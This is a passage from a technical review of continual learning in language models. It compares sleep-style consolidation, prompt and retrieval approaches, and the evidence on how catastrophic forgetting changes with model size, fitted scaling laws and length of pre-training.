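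The paper describes consolidation as transferring knowledge "with replay", and the model trains on text generated by an earlier version of itself. The method therefore violates a strict ban on replay but satisfies a looser rule against storing old examples. It needs no task labels or task boundaries because the step counter determines when the model sleeps.

The method relies partly on added capacity, as O-LoRA does when it adds an adapter for each task. A fast block can clear its experts after passing their content to a slower block, but the slowest block has nowhere to pass its content. Over a long enough stream, it will run out of spare experts unless the trainer adds more or overwrites old ones. The number of sleeps could also become a problem. If a step is one token and the fastest block updates every 1,000 steps, a phase of a billion tokens would require a million sleeps, each with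 its own distillation.

### What the sleep experiments tested

The evidence on forgetting comes from much shorter sequences. In the first test, Llama models with three and eight billion parameters learned to classify short texts as new classes arrived. The three datasets cover 150 types of user request, 77 types of banking question and 70 categories of encyclopedia entry. Hope with sleep was more accurate on all three than elastic weight consolidation, Hope without sleep, learning from the prompt alone, and a method that uses an external classifier. Beating elastic weight consolidation is weak evidence here, because that method barely helped on Split MNIST in the same class-incremental scenario. The test did not include ordinary replay, which would have been a more informative comparison.

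The second test used Manchu and Kalamang, two languages absent from the models' pre-training data. The models learned the languages one after the other, then translated phrases from both into English. A model that relied only on its context lost most of what it had gained. Hope kept more with each additional consolidation stage, and with three stages it came close to its scores from learning each language separately. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse than the context-only model on at least one language. The result is encouraging, but a sequence of two languages tests forgetting only once.

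For the third test, Behrouz and colleagues repeated SEAL's SQuAD experiment.

| Correct answers without the passage | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep, ordinary transformer | 48.1% | 44.3% |
| Sleep, four memory levels | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

With 200 passages, sleep answered 46.2% of the 974 questions correctly and SEAL answered 43.2%, a difference of about 29 questions. Most of the improvement over the original model comes from dreaming, in which the model writes its own training texts, since accuracy falls by ten points without it. All 200 passages go into one training run, as in SEAL's version, so the comparison tests how well the model learns the passages, not how well it remembers them after further training.

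Sleep's lead over SEAL on abstract puzzles is also small in absolute terms. With five attempts at each of eight test puzzles, Sleep succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts (80%) and SEAL in 29 (72.5%).

The paper argues that forgetting comes from a lack of capacity, but its test of the added weights used competition mathematics, which doesn't measure forgetting. Removing the new weights lowered an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the 2024 AIME from 79.2% to 78.2%, and two similar scores fell by about as much. Repeating the two-language experiment with the same distillation but no new weights would test the argument. A longer sequence of languages would show whether the benefit lasts.

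Sleep takes about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning for the same number of steps. However, Behrouz and colleagues report that fine-tuning needed 3.6 to 4.8 times as long as sleep to reach the same mathematics scores.

### Leaving knowledge in the prompt or a document store

A developer can also put new material in the prompt, or in a searchable store from which a program fetches relevant passages for each question. Using a store this way is called retrieval-augmented generation. Neither method can erase what the model has already learned, because the weights don't change.

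For facts, putting the source text in the prompt is hard to beat. In the natural-disasters experiment, even SDFT fell slightly short of the original model with the right article in its prompt. The 200 SQuAD passages, at roughly 150 tokens each, total about 30,000 tokens, which fits in the prompt of many current models.

Long prompts use a lot of memory, though. Llama 3.1 8B keeps about 131 kilobytes of intermediate results for every token in its context, so 30,000 tokens take up about 4 gigabytes and a billion would take 131 terabytes. A document store needs only several gigabytes for the same billion tokens, but the program has to find the right passage.

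Retrieving the right fact gets harder when facts keep changing, because an old and a new version can match a question equally well. *RAG or Learning?* (2026) reports that plain retrieval and several methods that update the weights struggled with continuously changing knowledge. It proposes arranging the retrieved evidence in a graph of how events developed, which requires no training.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of adapting Qwen3-8B, some of which change only the prompt. Two of these are GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best, and ACE, which maintains a set of notes. The paper does not test a retrieval store.

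In one test, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, and then to answer questions about biology. GEPA improved the finance score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of the gain during the biology phase. The weights had not changed, so restoring the old prompt would have restored the score. But a system that switches between saved prompts has to know which task it is facing, so it needs a task identifier. A simplified version of SDFT, in which the teacher is the model from the previous phase, was the only method to finish at or above the original scores on all three tasks.

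The second test used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. GEPA learned the changed facts best, with an F1 score of 0.24 in the last phase, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. The simplified SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. These results depend heavily on the data, because many of the recorded changes were only differences in formatting. When the paper filtered these out and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the conflict between old and new facts largely disappeared. Most methods then learned almost nothing, and the best reached only about 0.22, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model.

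The paper also tests methods that compress text into a small learned substitute for a long prompt. These methods learned little, even though, unlike most of the other methods, they received the data from all earlier phases again.

Prompts did help with practical skills. Adding notes from earlier attempts to the prompt raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate on three-step Gmail tasks from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful attempts raised the eight-billion-parameter model's rate on the same tasks from 0% to 40.0%. The two results come from different models and different kinds of help, so they don't show which approach is better.

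Writers also disagree about whether stored text can replace learning in principle. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, argue that retrieval is only lookup. They say it generalizes by finding similar stored cases, whereas weights can apply an abstract rule to a case unlike any before. The essay *When Memories Get Good* is more practical and predicts that better notes and longer contexts will provide a useful form of continual learning in 2026 and 2027, though it acknowledges that some models bring up their notes where they don't belong.

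Each position is plausible for a different kind of knowledge. A shop's refund policy is easy to look up, while fluency in Manchu depends on thousands of small regularities that no single passage contains. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces a benchmark that could help distinguish these kinds of knowledge. It tests whether a system can combine new facts with what it already knows, and whether it uses relevant facts that the question doesn't mention. A retrieval program is likely to miss those facts because the question gives it nothing to search for.

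A privacy rule that forbids keeping old data for replay would usually also forbid a document store. Someone who can't replay old data because they lack a released model's pre-training text can still use a store, because it needs only the new documents.

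## Do results on small models carry over to large ones?

Researchers have so far tested nearly all the methods on models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and many of them on models with fewer than one billion, but companies deploy much larger ones. Whether the results carry over depends on what "larger" means, because the number of parameters, the number of tokens per phase, the number of phases, and the length of pre-training tend to change together.

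Han and colleagues trained Pythia models, whose pre-training data is public, on the same 40 million tokens of Korean without replay, and measured how much the loss on English and code rose.

| Pythia model | New tokens per parameter | Rise in loss on old text |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.25 | 1.45 |
| 410 million | 0.099 | 0.66 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.028 | 0.47 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.0058 | 0.11 |
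| 12 billion | 0.0034 | 0.10 |

Forgetting falls steadily as models get larger, but the amount of new text per parameter also falls, by a factor of about 70. In separate runs that continued to 160 million tokens, the rise in loss grew between 40 million tokens and the end from 0.24 to 0.31 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and from 0.04 to 0.08 in the largest model. Han and colleagues conclude that the largest models forget little because they receive too little new text for their size, not because they are large.

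The data don't fully support that conclusion. By the end of its longer run, the largest model had been trained on about half as many new tokens per parameter as the 1.4-billion-parameter model in the table, but it had forgotten only a sixth as much. The difference may be due to its size or to its learning rate, which was ten times lower.

### Do larger models forget less?

In 2022, Vinay Ramasesh and others reported that larger pretrained models forget less. According to *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), they suggested that internal representations are closer to perpendicular in larger models, which would reduce interference. However, *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) cites earlier findings that scale does not help models that start from random weights, and that longer training can cancel the benefit of scale.

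In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) found instead that forgetting mostly got worse as models grew from 1.1 to 7.1 billion parameters. They trained four sizes of BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, on five writing tasks in turn, such as simplifying sentences and composing headlines, and measured how much general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension each model lost.

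Much of this disagreement can come from the choice of measure. The reading questions have four options, so a model that guesses would get about 25% of them right.

| Reading comprehension | BLOOMZ 1.1B | BLOOMZ 7.1B |
|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 36.8% | 48.8% |
| Score after five tasks | 27.3% | 33.1% |
| Points lost | 9.5 | 15.7 |
| Share of the original score lost | 26% | 32% |
| Share of the score above guessing lost | 81% | 66% |

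The larger model started with a higher score and lost more points and a larger share of that score, but it kept more of its above-chance ability. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, both models ended close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. The smaller one had started at 27.2%, so the test could hardly measure any forgetting in it. Luo and colleagues also suggest that the larger models' higher starting scores explain the trend.

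Even after the correction, the trend remains in mT0, a related model with a different architecture. The 1.2-billion-parameter version lost 55% of its above-chance reading score, and the 3.7-billion-parameter version lost 66%. Training history also mattered as much as size. LLaMA-7B lost an average of 35% of its MMLU score over the sequence, while Alpaca, the same model after general instruction training, lost 18%. That gap is nearly twice the one between the smallest and largest BLOOMZ models.

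A second difficulty is that larger models usually learn the new task better, which gives them more opportunity to forget. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues therefore compared models of several sizes by how much they forgot for a given gain on science questions. The larger models started with better general abilities, but the tradeoff under supervised fine-tuning was the same at every size. (The paper lists Luo and colleagues' study among those that found less forgetting in larger models, which is the reverse of its result.)

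Tests now extend to models with 80 billion parameters. Thede and colleagues found systematic differences between model families but no consistent effect of size. Their largest model is a mixture of experts that uses only about three billion of its weights for any one token, so it is unclear whether it counts as large or small for this purpose.

Whether a larger model forgets more or less than a smaller one can depend on the new material. Han and colleagues compared Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The larger model forgot more after training on mathematics (0.056 versus 0.043), about the same amount after training on code, and less after training on Korean (0.51 versus 0.66). Korean caused about 15 times as much forgetting as mathematics in the smaller model and 9 times as much in the larger one. Within each model, the share of tokens in the old text that occur fewer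 than 1,000 times in the new text correctly ranked the three subjects by how much forgetting they caused, but it did not predict how much one model would forget compared with another.

Larger models may forget less because training on other text interferes less with what they have learned. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, added a rare artificial task to the pre-training of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. In one test, 100 examples of the task arrived every 100 batches. Larger models retained more between these batches and could build on it the next time, while small ones kept starting over. The gradients from ordinary text often overlapped with the direction that the rare task needed in a model with 20 million parameters, but were almost perpendicular to it in a model with a billion.

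Their explanation is that a large model has room to learn the common material well. As its errors on that material shrink, the gradients weaken and stop overwriting the rare task. This may not help much in continual learning, where the new domain is unfamiliar and its gradients start out strong. The rare task also kept coming back, which an old domain may never do. When Huang and colleagues spaced the same number of examples further apart, the models learned the task less well.

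### Fitted laws of forgetting

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many small training runs, that predicts the outcome of a larger one. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, fitted one for LoRA adapters on Llama-2-7B-chat, using a set of instructions and a set of news articles. Forgetting here means how badly the fine-tuned model predicts what the original model would have said on Wikipedia text. With $P$ adapter weights and $S$ gradient steps, it follows

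$$\mathcal{L}_{f}(P,S) = s - c\left[\left(\frac{a}{P}\right)^{\alpha} + \left(\frac{b}{S}\right)^{\beta}\right]^{\rho},$$

where the other letters are fitted constants. Forgetting rises with more weights or more steps and levels off toward $s$. The formula accounts for 96% of the variation on the instructions and 98% on the news.

An even simpler rule worked almost as well. Each 0.1 reduction in fine-tuning loss came with 0.17 more forgetting on the instructions and 0.11 more on the news, largely regardless of the adapter's size. Kalajdzievski concludes that stopping early or training fewer weights cannot avoid forgetting if the model is to learn the same amount. But the experiments covered ranks from 8 to 256 and at most about four million tokens, and $P$ counts adapter weights, so the law does not describe what happens in a larger model.

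Comparing a model with its earlier version avoids the problem of different starting scores. After one of these runs, accuracy on a set of science questions had dropped only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the model answered a third of them differently. However, this measure also counts corrected mistakes as forgetting.

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, did vary model size. They pre-trained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, with 300,000 to 30 million tokens of each and between 0% and 5% replay. This took 1,500 runs. The loss on pre-training text after fine-tuning follows

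$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{after}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{before}} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of different new tokens and $p$ the share of replay. The constants $A$, $B$, $E$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the kind of text. Without replay, $p$ is zero and the middle term becomes $A D^{\beta}/N^{\alpha}$, so forgetting grows with new tokens and shrinks with parameters. $E$ is about 0.05 and barely depends on the text. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, which was higher in fine-tuning than at the end of pre-training.

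Their constants give roughly these values for 30 million new tokens:

| New text | Rise in loss without replay, 41M parameters | Rise in loss without replay, 1.27B parameters | Extra tokens that cancel the benefit of doubling the model | Increase in model size worth as much as 1% replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 1.8 | 0.20 | 3 times as many | 92-fold |
| Code from GitHub | 0.62 | 0.12 | 4 times as many | 16-fold |
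| Wikipedia | 0.17 | 0.07 | 40 times as many | 4-fold |

Larger models clearly forget less in these experiments, but increasing model size is a poor substitute for old data. For code, mixing in 1% of pre-training text reduces forgetting as much as making the model 16 times larger. Marek and colleagues found a consistent result when they compared using a larger model to penalizing changed predictions.

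Bethune and colleagues tested how well the law extrapolates by fitting it to models with up to 334 million parameters and 3 million tokens, then predicting the results for larger models and up to ten times as many tokens. The average error was 0.83% of the total loss, most of which the formula takes as given. If the loss is about 3, the error is 0.025, or a fifth of the predicted rise in loss for the largest model on code.

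For an eight-billion-parameter model and a billion tokens of code, the law gives a rise of about 0.12, the same as for 1.27 billion parameters and 30 million tokens, because the additional tokens cancel the benefit of size. This is only an illustration, since a billion tokens is 33 times the number tested. The two largest models were also fine-tuned at less than a third of the learning rate of the other three, which may account for some of the apparent benefit of size. Every model had been pre-trained on roughly 100 tokens per parameter, far fewer than many current models, so the law does not cover the effect of longer pre-training.

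The newest results do not all show this benefit, even for an unprotected model. In *Towards Continual Learning* (2026), models of every size lost 30 to 40 points on their earlier abilities after ordinary fine-tuning on science questions. A method called subspace tuning preserved more of those abilities as the models grew, while learning the new task about as well or better, so its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning increased with size. A method's lead can also shrink on a larger model, as ELLA's did sharply between T5-Large and Llama on the four-task benchmark.

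By contrast, Han and colleagues' one-line change to the optimizer carried over fairly well. It removed 44% of the forgetting of Korean training in the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, 45% at 1.4 billion, 60% at 6.9 billion and 65% at 12 billion. But across six repetitions with the 410-million-parameter model, the reduction ranged from 5% to 47%, and in the worst runs the model also learned much less Korean.

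### Longer pre-training can make a model more fragile

Models of the same size can differ greatly in how long they were pre-trained. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints from different points in OLMo-1B's pre-training and trained each to follow instructions. Before this training, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens was better than the one from 2.3 trillion. After it was trained to follow instructions, it scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of answers to ordinary requests, and about 2% lower on science questions. Overall, it was no better than a checkpoint pre-trained on half as many tokens.

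They call this catastrophic overtraining. It appeared in OLMo-1B after about 2.5 trillion pre-training tokens, but not in the seven-billion-parameter models, which they tested up to 3 trillion. Larger models may still be susceptible, because 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per parameter for them, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model. If the effect depends on tokens per parameter, it would appear in a seven-billion-parameter model at around 17 trillion tokens. Llama 3 8B, which was pre-trained on 15 trillion, is not far from that.

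The OLMo checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate was still falling, which could have affected the comparison. Springer and colleagues therefore pre-trained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero in each run. They then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had pre-trained longer, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

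Their linear model offers an explanation. Pre-training learns strong patterns first and weaker ones later, and each new pattern is something that noise can damage. If $\sigma$ is the strength of the next pattern, $d$ the number of input dimensions and $\gamma$ the size of the noise, then learning that pattern changes the loss after noise by at least

$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma)\,\sigma .$$

Once patterns are weaker than $2d\gamma^2$, this is positive, so learning each one hurts the model more after the disturbance than it helped before. A lower learning rate makes the disturbance smaller, so that point comes later in pre-training, but it may also prevent the model from learning the new task. Even when Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each new task, fine-tuning on mathematics or code eventually damaged the general abilities of longer-trained models more than the additional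 pre-training had improved them.

*The impact of model size on catastrophic forgetting in Online Continual Learning* (2024) cites older work that found the opposite for images, with pretrained models forgetting less when their pre-training dataset was larger. Both findings could hold if more data helps while a model is still learning broadly useful features and hurts once it is refining weak ones. Nobody seems to have located that turning point in a model with tens of billions of parameters.

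Early training can also impair later learning. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and one billion parameters on code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of training and mostly on English for the second. At all three sizes, these models ended with a higher loss on English than models that had started with English. In small image networks, a similar effect almost disappeared as the networks got wider.

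The two experiments don't conflict, because the larger language models were also trained on more data, while the image networks grew with no change to their training procedure. Part of the effect in the language models could come from extra training on English, since a model that started with English was trained on about twice as much of it. Harwani and Zheng report that each half was long enough for training to nearly level off, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. Their remedy mixes a sample of the later text into training from the start, so it requires knowing in advance what the later text will be.

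### Which combinations remain untested?

The next table arranges methods by model size and the length of the sequence. All of them train without old examples or task identifiers, although TFGN needs a signal when its first phase ends. Amounts in brackets are per phase.

| Parameters | One phase | 2 to 6 phases | 7 to 19 phases | 20 or more domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Optimizer change for output embeddings (40 to 400 million tokens) | TFGN (1 billion tokens) | FiUni, OnEDIT (about 1,000 examples) | Empty |
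| 1 to 14 billion | Optimizer change for output embeddings (40 to 160 million tokens); LayRA (1.2 billion tokens); sparse memory (1,000 facts) | Reptile (100 billion tokens); TFGN (1 billion tokens); GRPO, SDFT, OnEDIT (prompts and answers) | FiUni (about 1,000 examples) | Empty |
| 15 to 69 billion | Subspace tuning (one set of science questions) | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| 70 billion or more | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |

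No published method in the table has been tested on both a long sequence and a large amount of text. FiUni was tested on fifteen tasks, but at 200 tokens per example, each task had only about 200,000 tokens. Reptile was tested with 100 billion tokens per phase, but on at most five languages, and the five-language model degraded badly. Other groups, including developers who keep their training methods secret, may have run experiments that belong in the table's empty cells.

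The results in the one-phase column are weak evidence about continual learning of any kind. A single phase doesn't test whether a method preserves what the model learned in that phase, or whether the model confuses one task with another. Small losses can also be hard to detect in short sequences. A one-point loss on a 500-question test is well within the margin of error, but a model that lost a point in every phase would be 20 points worse after 20 phases.

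Some experiments use longer sequences, but they do not fill the table's last column. The models that memorized 100 sets of questions in a row needed task boundaries, and the most successful combination of methods rehearsed text that the model had generated. The sparse-memory experiment presented 1,000 facts one after another, but they were all trivia, so it provides little evidence about moving between 20 different domains.

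The strongest evidence at 70 billion parameters or more comes from Thede and colleagues, who fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only in a single phase that already included general examples. Among the remedies they tested, penalizing changes across the whole model reduced forgetting but also made the model learn less from the training. These experiments therefore measure forgetting in large models under fairly mild conditions, but they don't show that a replay-free method can prevent it over a sequence of training phases.

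Filling the cells would not take much compute by the standards of a company that trains its own models. Training a 70-billion-parameter model for 20 phases of a billion tokens each would take about $8 \times 10^{21}$ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly 1% of what it took to pre-train Llama 3 8B. Many university groups could train a one-billion-parameter model on the same 20 domains, which would take less than a sixth of the compute needed to pre-train the largest model in Bethune and colleagues' study.
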